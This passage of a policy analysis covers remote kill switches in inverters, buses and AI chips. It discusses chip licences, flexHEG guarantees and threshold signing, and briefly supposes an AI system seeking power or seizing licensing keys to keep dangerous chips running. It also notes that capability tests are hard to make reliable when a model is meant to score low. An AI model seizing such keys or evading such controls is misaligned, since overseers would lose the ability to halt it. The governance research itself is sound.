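The clearest known case of a maker's software stopping inverters arose from a commercial dispute in the United States. In November 2024, some inverters stopped working and displayed an instruction for owners to contact their dealer. BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to 15 November.

Early reports blamed the shutdown on Sol-Ark, an American brand whose inverters contain hardware and software from the Chinese company Deye. Sol-Ark replied that it had no control over Deye's actions, that the affected units were Deye-branded, and that sellers had brought them into the United States and Puerto Rico without authorisation. BornCity later added a correction saying that the shutdown had not affected any Sol-Ark inverters.

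Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely. It told heise online that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a pop-up (*Photovoltaics*). The company said each device regularly checks whether it is authorised and shows the message automatically if the check fails. It said the purpose was safety, because the units lacked UL certification, an American safety approval. It added that its contracts barred distributors from selling such products in the United States.

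Rossmann Group's consumer rights wiki instead states that Deye deliberately disabled inverters over the internet because it believed that someone had imported them outside its exclusive deal with an American distributor. A joint statement of 19 November by EG4 Electronics (2024) and its partner Luxpowertek, which sell rival inverters, gives this some support. It says that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which a safety warning would be unlikely to mention.

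Neither side has published the code or the number of inverters affected, but if the inverters stopped because they failed the authorisation check that Deye describes, that check is a kill switch. The inverters had evidently been working before mid-November, so something must have changed. Deye could have withdrawn their permission on a server, or a date already in the software could have passed. In either case, somebody had written a rule that made a household's power depend on the company's sales territories or its view of American safety standards.

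### What Reuters reported in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment to look for security problems had found communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters that were not listed in the product documents. One of Reuters' two unnamed sources said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

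Utilities usually install firewalls to stop their inverters from communicating directly with China. The sources feared that a hidden radio could bypass the firewall. One said this amounted to "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid".

The report does not support that conclusion. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined. Nobody published a photograph, a model number or a recording of a radio sending data. The sources also did not claim that anyone had used a device to stop an inverter. A manufacturer might leave a radio off the parts list through carelessness, or use the same circuit board in products for several markets. When asked about the devices, the US Department of Energy said that such functions might not have "malicious intent" but that buyers needed to know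 about them.

Security specialists and the trade press were cautious. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and credible named sources. pv magazine India said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the information.

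Some public bodies described the parts less carefully. *Suspicious Devices Found in Chinese-Made Inverters* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, described them as "so-called 'kill switches'" and said investigators had confirmed their presence. The European Union's security research institute, EUISS, wrote that analysts had identified components "designed to allow backdoor communication", although Reuters' sources had not shown what the parts were for.

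The case against Chinese inverters also does not depend on the hidden radios. Podewils told Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, that every inverter manufacturer can update its products' firmware over the internet. Experts told Reuters that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. Beijing could therefore try to use the ordinary update channel, at least where no firewall blocks it. According to DW, no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

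### Lithuania's law on remote access

On 12 November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of larger solar farms, wind farms and batteries, the public broadcaster LRT (2024) reported. The measure targeted a connection that was already publicly known. The Deye shutdown happened three days later, so it cannot have prompted the vote.

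Under Lithuania's law, entities from countries on the government's list of national security threats must not be able to adjust a plant's power remotely or turn it on or off, according to ESMC's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*. The law covers installations above 100 kilowatts, and Lithuania had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size at the time. The rules took effect for new plants on 1 May 2025, and owners of existing ones had until 1 May 2026 to comply, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024).

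Owners may still buy Chinese inverters. pv Europe notes that the law restricts only a manufacturer's direct remote access, so a third party can handle updates and maintenance. An owner might hire a Lithuanian company to run the control system and block all other traffic. This is much cheaper than replacing the inverters, though some older plants needed new equipment to comply.

The approach leaves out most home systems, and 300,000 homes with 10 kilowatts each would total 3 gigawatts across Europe. The third party could also install a harmful update without recognising it. If the radios that Reuters described exist and work as its sources feared, a manufacturer could bypass the local controller. Lithuania's energy minister, Žygimantas Vaičiūnas, said in May 2026 that new European projects should use inverters from the EU or the United States. He also said Europe needed "additional measures"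 for the Chinese parts already on its grid.

### The EU's limits on funding

In December 2025 the European Commission published an economic security doctrine that named solar inverters as a high-risk dependency, according to pv magazine's *EU security doctrine highlights high-risk dependency on Chinese solar inverters* (2025). Its first restriction, issued as guidance in April 2026, bars EU funding for energy projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. The restriction applies to suppliers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but of these countries only China sells many inverters.

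pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026) quotes the Commission's terms. Projects already in the pipeline could keep their Chinese inverters if developers notified the Commission by 1 May and the projects went forward for a decision before 1 November. Other projects connected to the EU grid had to exclude high-risk suppliers straight away. The Commission refused to postpone the November deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, as Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported.

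The term "phase-out" overstates what the guidance does. Developers who don't use EU money can still install Chinese inverters, and the guidance does not address the 200 gigawatts already installed.

The Commission has not made all its evidence public. An official told reporters on 4 May that the assessment drew on classified and unclassified material from several member states (Pacheco, 2026, *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*). The official warned that, in the worst case, the countries concerned could cause blackouts. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU rejected the idea that Beijing might use energy as a weapon and said the Commission risked treating ordinary commercial technology as a security threat.

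European manufacturers will gain from the restriction, just as Chinese chipmakers gained from Beijing's limits on Nvidia. The Commission says it acted for economic security and not to help industry. Companies from Japan and South Korea can still supply EU-funded projects, which supports that claim. But the restriction was also easier to adopt because Europe has other suppliers. Its factories can make about 95 gigawatts of inverters a year and its buyers need about 90, though the models made don't always match the models needed. The IEA estimates that avoiding Chinese suppliers adds just under 2% to the cost of a large solar farm. For small systems, the extra cost is about 3–4% with common string inverters, which each serve a row of panels, and around 20% with hybrid models and microinverters.

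Forecasts of the effect on solar construction vary widely. Abnett and colleagues calculated in June that the restriction would affect at least 14 gigawatts of new capacity, more than a fifth of what the EU installs in a year. In Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the exposed demand at just over 21 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, or about 5 a year. It expects installations in Central and Eastern Europe to fall at least 5% below its earlier forecast. Jan Krčmář of the Czech Solar Association predicted a drop of at least two-thirds within three years, but his association's members include Huawei.

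Wider restrictions may follow. In January 2026, the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act so that it could exclude high-risk companies from key infrastructure, according to PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers*. Governments were still negotiating the proposal in late 2026. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a September draft under which companies would be judged one by one. In October, experts advising the Commission recommended limits in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems, according to *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026).

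The United States has gone further. TaiyangNews' *US FCC Tightens Rules On Foreign Power Inverters* reports that in 2026 the US communications regulator effectively barred new models of inverters made in any foreign country. On paper, the US now treats Austrian and Chinese inverters as the same kind of risk.

### Ruter's test of two buses

To investigate a Chinese-made bus, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, secretly moved two electric buses to Sandvika, near Oslo, where experts dismantled them in a space that blocked all outside signals, according to MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks*. Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that the site was a mine at Franzefoss and that Ruter named the project "Lion Cage". One bus was a brand-new model from the Chinese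 company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

Ruter published its findings in late October 2025. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, on Ruter's website, describes two questions that the experts examined, one of which was whether the buses could be used for surveillance. The experts found that the cameras had no internet connection, so there was no risk of the buses transmitting pictures.

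Ruter also examined whether anyone could interfere with the buses from outside. Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. The connection gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, so a technician had to connect to it physically to update it.

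The experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has since addressed them. This may be the test's most practical finding, because intruders might have exploited such weaknesses without help from Yutong or the Chinese government.

ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access. Ruter did not claim to have found a hidden function for stopping the bus or a way to steer one remotely, and it did not describe a demonstration of stopping a bus over the network. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, states that Ruter judged the Yutong buses to be a national security risk, which is stronger than Ruter's own wording.

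The comparison between the two makers also doesn't separate the effect of country from the effect of age, because Ruter tested a new Chinese bus against an older European one. Manufacturers have been adding remote updates to their vehicles over time, so a new European bus might have the same kind of access. Ruter would have had to test new buses from both makers to rule out age as the explanation.

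### Yutong's answer and the operators' remedies

Yutong said remote control of its buses was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the systems that control the vehicle. It keeps data from buses in the EU on Amazon servers in Frankfurt, where the data is encrypted and access is restricted.

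Yutong's account is partly compatible with Ruter's findings. If "remote control" means driving the bus from a distance, Ruter never said that Yutong could do it. Yutong's promise to ask for approval also concerns the company's conduct, while Ruter was describing what the connection would permit. But the two accounts conflict over what the connection reaches, since Ruter found a path to the battery and power controls. Ruter's version is more credible because its experts examined the bus directly. However, Ruter published only a summary of its technical results, so outsiders cannot check the finding in detail.

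The remedies Ruter described depend on the bus's simple design. The bus's systems have few links to one another, and its critical functions have only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can cut the bus off by blocking that connection. Ruter is also adding a delay to incoming signals, so that its staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus, and developing firewalls to keep control local. An operator could also test each update on one bus before releasing it to the fleet.

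These measures greatly reduce the chance of a sudden command stopping every bus at once. They are less effective against a harmful update that does nothing at first. The date-triggered lock in Newag's trains, for example, would probably have passed a short trial. An operator that completely isolates its buses avoids this problem, but it loses remote diagnosis and has to install security fixes by hand, as VDL's customers do.

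Ruter is also setting stricter security requirements for future purchases and working with the authorities on national rules. It wants these in place before the next generation of buses arrives, because vehicles with more driver assistance will have more connected systems and be harder to isolate. None of the steps Ruter listed involves taking its Yutong buses off the road. In November 2025, Danish authorities began looking for ways to close the same kind of access in Chinese-made buses.

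### How the evidence compares with the case against Nvidia

| Accusation | Product | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| CAC against Nvidia, July 2025 | H20 chip | None from the chip itself |
| Unnamed sources to Reuters, May 2025 | Unnamed inverters and batteries | None beyond the sources' word |
| European Commission, 2026 | Inverters from four countries | Officials' summary of a partly classified assessment |
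| Ruter on Yutong, October 2025 | One new bus | Test design, the connection found and its limits |

Ruter supported its concerns with much better evidence than the CAC did. It examined the product, named the part that provided access, and reported its reassuring finding about the cameras as well as the worrying one about access. This gave Yutong a specific claim to respond to and Ruter a specific problem to fix. Nvidia had only the CAC's general suspicion to answer, which is much harder to disprove.

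The European case against inverters is closer to the CAC's than to Ruter's, because the Commission has asked the public to accept partly secret evidence for the claim that China might use remote access against Europe. The Commission did start with a stronger basis for concern than the CAC did, since manufacturers openly acknowledge remote access and the Deye shutdown showed that an inverter can stop when its maker's software withholds authorisation.

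Ruter also set itself the easier task of looking for a connection. A SIM card and its wiring are far easier to find than a hidden trigger in a GPU. Its experts proved only that the maker has legitimate access to the bus, which it could misuse. Nvidia probably has similar access to the H20 through its signed firmware. This access could justify precautions like Oslo's, but it is not a "backdoor".

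## Proposed safeguards for a power to disable AI chips

Ruter made its buses safer by limiting what Yutong could do to them remotely. Some AI researchers, by contrast, would add a new power to disable AI chips in an emergency, and then limit who could use it. They worry mainly about an AI system that acts dangerously or a state that breaks an international agreement on AI.

### What a shutdown could achieve

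Stopping the processors an AI system runs on stops the system, even if nobody understands what it is doing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Other companies would probably be using the same method, some of them in countries with little oversight. If every chip needed a short-term licence to run, a regulator could halt the work by not renewing the licences.

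A government usually has simpler ways than a chip switch to stop a data centre on its own territory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the most basic one, unplugging the building from its main and backup power. A law can also let the government order the company that runs the system to stop it. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a US proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. But such an order would not stop a stolen copy of a model running abroad. A switch in the chip would be most useful when the owner refuses to cooperate or is unknown.

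Suppose several governments agree to pause the training of very large models and one of them resumes. The others could impose sanctions, stop selling it chips or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. If they also controlled the licences its chips needed to run, they could stop the chips it already had without using force. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that controls on the chip could work where deterrence fails, against terrorists who do not fear punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

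### Limits of the emergency case

A switch stops only the chips that contain it. Huawei's processors would keep running, and so would older Nvidia chips whose owners had not installed new firmware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses an "Off Switch" for AI, leaves open how much of the world's computing power is in consumer hardware and how quickly a country could produce AI chips in secret. Replacing existing chips would also be slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the new hardware and another four years for it to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the switch would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

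An expiring licence can disable a chip without a connection, so smuggled and disconnected chips are less of a problem. Petrie and colleagues consider expiring licences the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

An expiring licence disables chips only when it runs out. If an AI system could do serious harm within a day, a licence with three weeks left would not stop it, and somebody would still have to cut the power. Expiring licences are much better suited to slow emergencies, such as a state resuming a training run that takes months.

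A general shutdown would also hurt people uninvolved in the emergency, such as those who depend on the hospital scanners and air-traffic radar that Reber mentioned. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, so that officials could shut down the AI without disrupting other services. This would not help a hospital whose software relied on a large AI model.

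Finally, someone else might seize the switch, which Reber called a single point of failure. An attacker or an AI system that obtained the licensing keys could keep dangerous chips running and refuse licences to everyone else, including the people trying to respond. That would be worse than having no switch. Destroying every copy of the keys would eventually disable all the chips for good. Petrie recommends storing the keys in dedicated security hardware, keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the effect of any one theft or accident.

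### Operating licences

Two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, described operating licences for AI chips in January 2024. CNAS (2024) suggested starting with firmware updates for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, and linking each operating licence to the terms of the export licence. RAND worked on offline licensing, the scheme that Petrie later turned into a detailed firmware design. Ansari reports that in RAND's version, a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal computing performance. An H100 would still perform about 10 trillion operations a second, enough to retrieve data but far too few to train a large model.

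In Petrie's 2024 design, the owner of a disconnected chip could still get a licence by sending the regulator the chip's identity number and any required details about its location and purpose, by email if necessary. The regulator would sign the licence, and the chipmaker could deliver it. Petrie thought chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve bad applications to avoid the publicity of a refusal. If inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing those chips.

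A regulator could also attach conditions. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, that a company might be able to deploy a model only if the model first scored high enough on a safety test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let a national regulator or treaty body approve or deny renewals based on current risks and the owner's compliance with safety rules.

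Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of "security blocks" would each control a simple operation that the chip needs, such as routing data. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and sends it back. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. A block needs at most 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

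The blocks would take up little space, but they would need many licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would then have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers would have to sign them automatically, so at least some of the keys would be in constant use and could not stay locked away between emergencies.

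Whoever signs the licences holds the power to disable the chips. A buyer can read each licence, see when it expires and test what happens when it does. If the maker published the design, experts could also compare it with sample chips, although *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

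Nobody has built a full system of this kind. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that hardware off-switches still need research and development. Existing products contain some of the parts, including the H100's secure boot and Nvidia's expiring licences for virtual machines.

Operating licences do not address the CAC's reported fear that Washington might one day threaten a shutdown. An owner cannot tell by inspecting a chip whether the regulator will renew its licence next year. CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of a good hardware control because it puts the customer's security and privacy first. An operating licence would also deter thieves, but it would leave the owner dependent on someone else's approval.

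### A 30-day licence that needs three of five signatures

Splitting control among several governments could reduce that fear. Suppose each chip in a data centre needs a licence that lasts 30 days. Five governments each hold one signing key, and any three of them can renew a licence.

The operator asks for renewals 10 days early, to be safe. It sends all five governments a list of its chips, a fresh random number from each chip and whatever report the rules require. Each government decides for itself whether to sign. Once three have signed, the operator loads their signatures onto the chips. Each chip checks that the signatures come from three different keys and cover its own random number, then adds 30 days to its permission. It makes no difference whether the other two governments refused or didn't answer.

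Suppose three governments decide to stop the data centre. The other two cannot renew the licences by themselves, but each chip keeps running until its current licence expires. If the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, no chip stops in the first 10 days, half have stopped by day 25, and the last stops on day 40. The 10-day margin that protects an honest operator from a late signature also delays the shutdown of a dangerous operator's chips by 10 days.

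A one-day licence would stop chips much sooner in an emergency, but a single day's network failure could also stop every honest customer's chips. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup ways to deliver new ones. A licence could also be measured in clock cycles, so that the chip would not need to track the date. Thirty days of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. But a chip in storage would use none of them, so it could still run for 30 days whenever someone switched it on.

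Splitting control also protects buyers from accidents. Suppose each government fails to sign in time for one in 20 renewals, for unrelated reasons. If one government controlled the licences, the data centre would have a 46% chance of missing at least one of its 12 renewals in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If three of five governments had to sign, the data centre would miss a renewal only when at least three failed to sign the same one, and the chance of that happening in a year would be about 1.4%.

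If k of n key holders must sign for the chips to keep running, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing.

| Rule | Signatures that keep the chips running | Refusals that stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of six | 4 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures would let any one government disable the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a buyer could rely on a single friendly government, but so could a company running a dangerous project. Under the three-of-five rule, a thief with two keys could not issue a licence, but if three governments lost their keys and had no backups, nobody could ever renew one.

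Buyers could verify how many keys the chip accepts and that two signatures do not unlock it, but not that the governments would decide independently. If three of the five governments usually followed Washington, buyers would have little more protection than if Washington held the only key.

Splitting a signing key is ordinary cryptography, but according to Ansari nobody has built a prototype that uses a split key to control AI training runs. Designers would still have to decide how to choose the governments and what happens when one stops responding.

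### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A basic operating licence turns a whole chip on or off. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a chip block particular kinds of computation under rules agreed in advance. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without ruining the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. ARIA, a British government research agency, later commissioned Petrie and colleagues to develop the idea.

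In one proposed design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can block work that breaks the rules. It can also sign a statement about the work, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. If sensors detect tampering with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

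A simple rule would cap the computing used to train any one model, for example at 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their top speed would reach that cap in about 29 days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how each device could keep a running count of all the operations, across the whole cluster, that contributed to the data it holds. When the count reached the cap, the devices would block further training without waiting for a government to act.

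This would avoid the wait for a licence to expire, but only for dangers already written into the rules. A more ambitious rule could require tests of a model's abilities during training and stop the run if the scores were too high. Petrie and colleagues say that making such tests reliable when a developer wants its model to score low is still a very difficult open problem.

The power to disable a chip belongs to whoever signs its rules, which could be the chip's owner alone or a group of major states. The devices might also have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working, so whoever signs the updates could shut them down by withholding one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that no single state could rewrite the rules. A state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without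 the guarantee processor, but the other states would have time to react.

Petrie and colleagues also propose a set of permanently allowed uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips, or programs that the authorities had approved as safe, would keep running without a licence. A hospital's scanner software could be approved in this way. These exemptions are the most direct answer to the problem of shared services, but each one weakens the switch. If officials approved an AI model and later found that it was dangerous, they could not reliably withdraw the permission.

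Buyers could check more of this design than of the others. The hardware and software would be open source, and experts from rival states could take sample devices apart to compare them with the published plans. Engineers have built some of the pieces, including a prototype for testing an AI model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's developer. But Petrie and colleagues expect that a very secure version could take several years, and that early versions might have to be less secure.

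The design does not remove the fear that the rule-makers will abuse their position, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They would reduce the danger by requiring several major states to approve every rule. States could also limit the devices to verifying claims about AI work, with no power to block it. Buyers would then have much less to fear, but the devices could not stop AI work in an emergency.

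### Foster's plan for GPU licences

US Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, which would be checked before a chip could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The bill would go further than the Chip Security Act, but it has no text yet, so it is not clear who would issue the licences or how long they would last.

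Foster described one possible version in a talk soon after he and his colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he suggested renewing licences about every six months. A GPU would check its licence against a trusted timer at each startup and would not start unless the licence was valid. He said Nvidia's modules already contain such a timer.

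Six months is far too long for most AI emergencies. The plan better suits Foster's other purposes, which are to make smuggled chips useless and to give regulators a regular chance to ask companies how they are using their chips. In his example, Elon Musk decides to stop reporting, and officials can raise this when his licences come up for renewal. The licences would give the US government influence over American companies as well as foreign ones.

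In the talk, Foster suggested giving a key to each of six countries and letting any four of them issue a licence, so that Washington would not control the licences alone. The holders would come from the "six or eight" democracies that control essential steps in making AI chips, such as the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. He said scientists he knew abroad deeply distrusted the US government, and that other democracies would not let President Trump alone decide who could run GPUs. Sharing the keys would also keep the system working if one holder disappeared, as Taiwan's government might after an invasion. He hoped negotiating the conditions for a licence would give international AI safety conferences something real to decide.

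The four-of-six rule would reassure the Netherlands or Japan more than Malaysia, which Foster mentioned as a place where even trusted companies might need closer checks. A Malaysian data centre would need four foreign governments to keep approving its chips, and its own government would have no key. If the design were public, buyers could verify the rule, but they would still have no vote.

### Whether a rival state would accept such chips

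Sceptics think that no rival of the United States would install chips that foreigners could disable. Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative even if engineers can make it work, because it would give a few chipmaking states power over infrastructure that every country needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose work supporters often compare with AI agreements, inspects nuclear sites with their governments' consent and cannot switch them off. It is therefore a better precedent for verification than for a kill switch.

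China's reaction to the H20 supports the sceptics, because an openly declared switch under American control would confirm what the CAC suspected. Foster's shared keys would not help, since one of his aims is to keep advanced chips away from China. If China held one of five keys and any three were enough, the other holders could still outvote it. If every government had to sign, Beijing could stop American data centres by refusing, and Congress would surely never accept that.

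A rival can also make its own chips, even if they are worse. Ansari cites a game-theory study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's development of its own technology. A compulsory off switch could have the same effect.

Petrie and colleagues agree that a worldwide system is very unlikely unless major states come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. They imagine that security requirements and export controls would spread the devices first, and that an alarming incident would later persuade governments to use them for an international agreement. By their rough estimate, states would keep to the agreement if cheating offered at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory were worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as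 the agreement.

Those numbers fit a simple calculation in which losing the race and a catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as the value of 1 for staying in the agreement. The result depends heavily on what governments believe. If a government thought victory was worth three times as much as the agreement, cheating would be worth about 2, and the government would have a strong reason to leave.

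Petrie and colleagues also suggest that each state could lock its own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period, in return for a similar promise from the other side. This is the easiest version for China and the United States to accept because neither would have to give its rival a key, but it also means that neither could stop the other's chips if an unexpected danger appeared.

The sceptics are probably right for the next several years. Licences could still help with an accident at an American laboratory or with chips stolen from an allied data centre, because neither use requires Beijing's consent. They would not stop a Chinese project running on Huawei's processors.

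## How leverage and trust depend on each other

The power that Petrie's and Foster's chip licences would create depends on how many people keep buying such chips, which depends partly on how much buyers fear that power. Economists and political scientists studied versions of this problem long before anyone proposed an off switch for GPUs.

### The hold-up problem

A hold-up problem arises when a buyer has to invest in a relationship before knowing how the seller will behave, and the investment would be worth much less with any other seller. No contract can cover every future situation, so the seller may later demand better terms from a buyer who would lose much of the investment by leaving. A buyer who expects this will invest less, even when both sides would gain from the full investment.

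Suppose a company could spend €100 million on buildings, software and training for one maker's chips. The investment would be worth €130 million if the chips kept running, but only €30 million if the company had to change makers. Once it has spent the money, the company would pay up to €100 million to avoid a cut-off. If the two sides split that amount, the company pays €50 million and ends up €20 million worse off than if it had never invested. It therefore doesn't invest, and nobody gets the €30 million gain.

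A kill switch makes the problem worse because it extends the bargaining to machines the buyer already owns and could otherwise use until they failed. A contract could forbid the maker from using the switch for commercial gain, but it could not stop the maker's government from changing the law.

### Control over network hubs as a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how governments gain this kind of power over foreigners. They argue that global finance and communications networks become concentrated in a few hubs, whereas many liberal scholars had expected global networks to spread power widely and make countries depend on one another. Newcomers tend to join the hub that already has the most connections, and a service often becomes more useful as more people use it. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but governments with legal authority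 over them can use them to coerce other countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Location checks on GPUs would give Washington some of the power to watch, and a kill switch would let it cut others off.

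To use a hub against other countries, a government needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the order. The United States and its allies could monitor and cut off users of SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, as long as they agreed. The US government could make internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off other countries. AI chips are closer to the internet case for now, since Congress is close to requiring location checks but has not required an off switch.

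The theory fits some kinds of hardware better than others. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, and they had only anecdotal evidence that supply chains work in the same way. The single maker of EUV machines resembles a hub much more than the makers of DUV machines do.

### Whether the power undermines itself

The central argument is that the power to disable hardware gives the maker's government leverage only while others depend on that hardware, and buyers who fear the power reduce their dependence. The leverage therefore shrinks, perhaps to less than the government would have had without the power.

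Market share is a poor measure of dependence. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the idea that a country is dependent to the extent that it could not find good substitutes if trade stopped. Most later researchers measured trade flows instead, which are easier to observe. A region that buys 90% of its chips from one maker might have little to fear if rivals could quickly supply equally good ones, while a region that buys only 10% might be very vulnerable if its hospitals run on that maker's chips.

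Economic theory also supports the second step. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), countries first decide how far to rely on a dominant country's services, and the dominant country then threatens to cut them off unless they meet its demands. Suppose a country earns 100 with the foreign service and 70 with its own weaker alternative. The dominant country can demand up to 30, which leaves the other with the 70 it could have earned anyway. But if everyone in the country used the home alternative, it would improve, perhaps to 75. A government that foresees the demand will therefore ban the foreign service, and the dominant country will get nothing.

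Clayton and his co-authors call this result stark, and their more general model predicts only a tendency to move away. One reason to stay is that a single large supplier is often the most efficient. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) describes diversification as the main defence against a chokepoint but notes that it leaves countries with duplication and lost efficiency. A company may also reasonably leave the expense of diversifying to someone else, since it would bear only a small part of the national harm from a cut-off. Governments have a stronger reason to act, which may be why so many responses to feared kill switches have come from them.

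The third step does not always follow, because the dominant country can limit its demands. If it could credibly promise to take only 10 in the example above, the other country would keep 90 and go on using the service. Both would be better off than after a ban. Clayton and colleagues interpret some international institutions as rules that preserve a powerful country's influence by restraining it. A licence that needs signatures from several governments could work similarly for chips.

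A government that expects an AI emergency within two years might accept a switch that will be much weaker in ten years. It would still have to worry about what happens if the emergency comes later than expected.

### A worked example

Suppose a maker supplies 90% of the AI chips in use in a region and can disable them remotely. If buyers who fear a shutdown shift ten percentage points of that share to rivals each year, the maker will supply 40% after five years. A shutdown would then leave 60% of the region's chips working, up from 10% at the start.

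The harm that the maker can threaten falls even faster at first. Clayton and colleagues use a standard trade formula for how much more a buyer must pay for an equivalent supply after losing one source:

cost multiple = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)).

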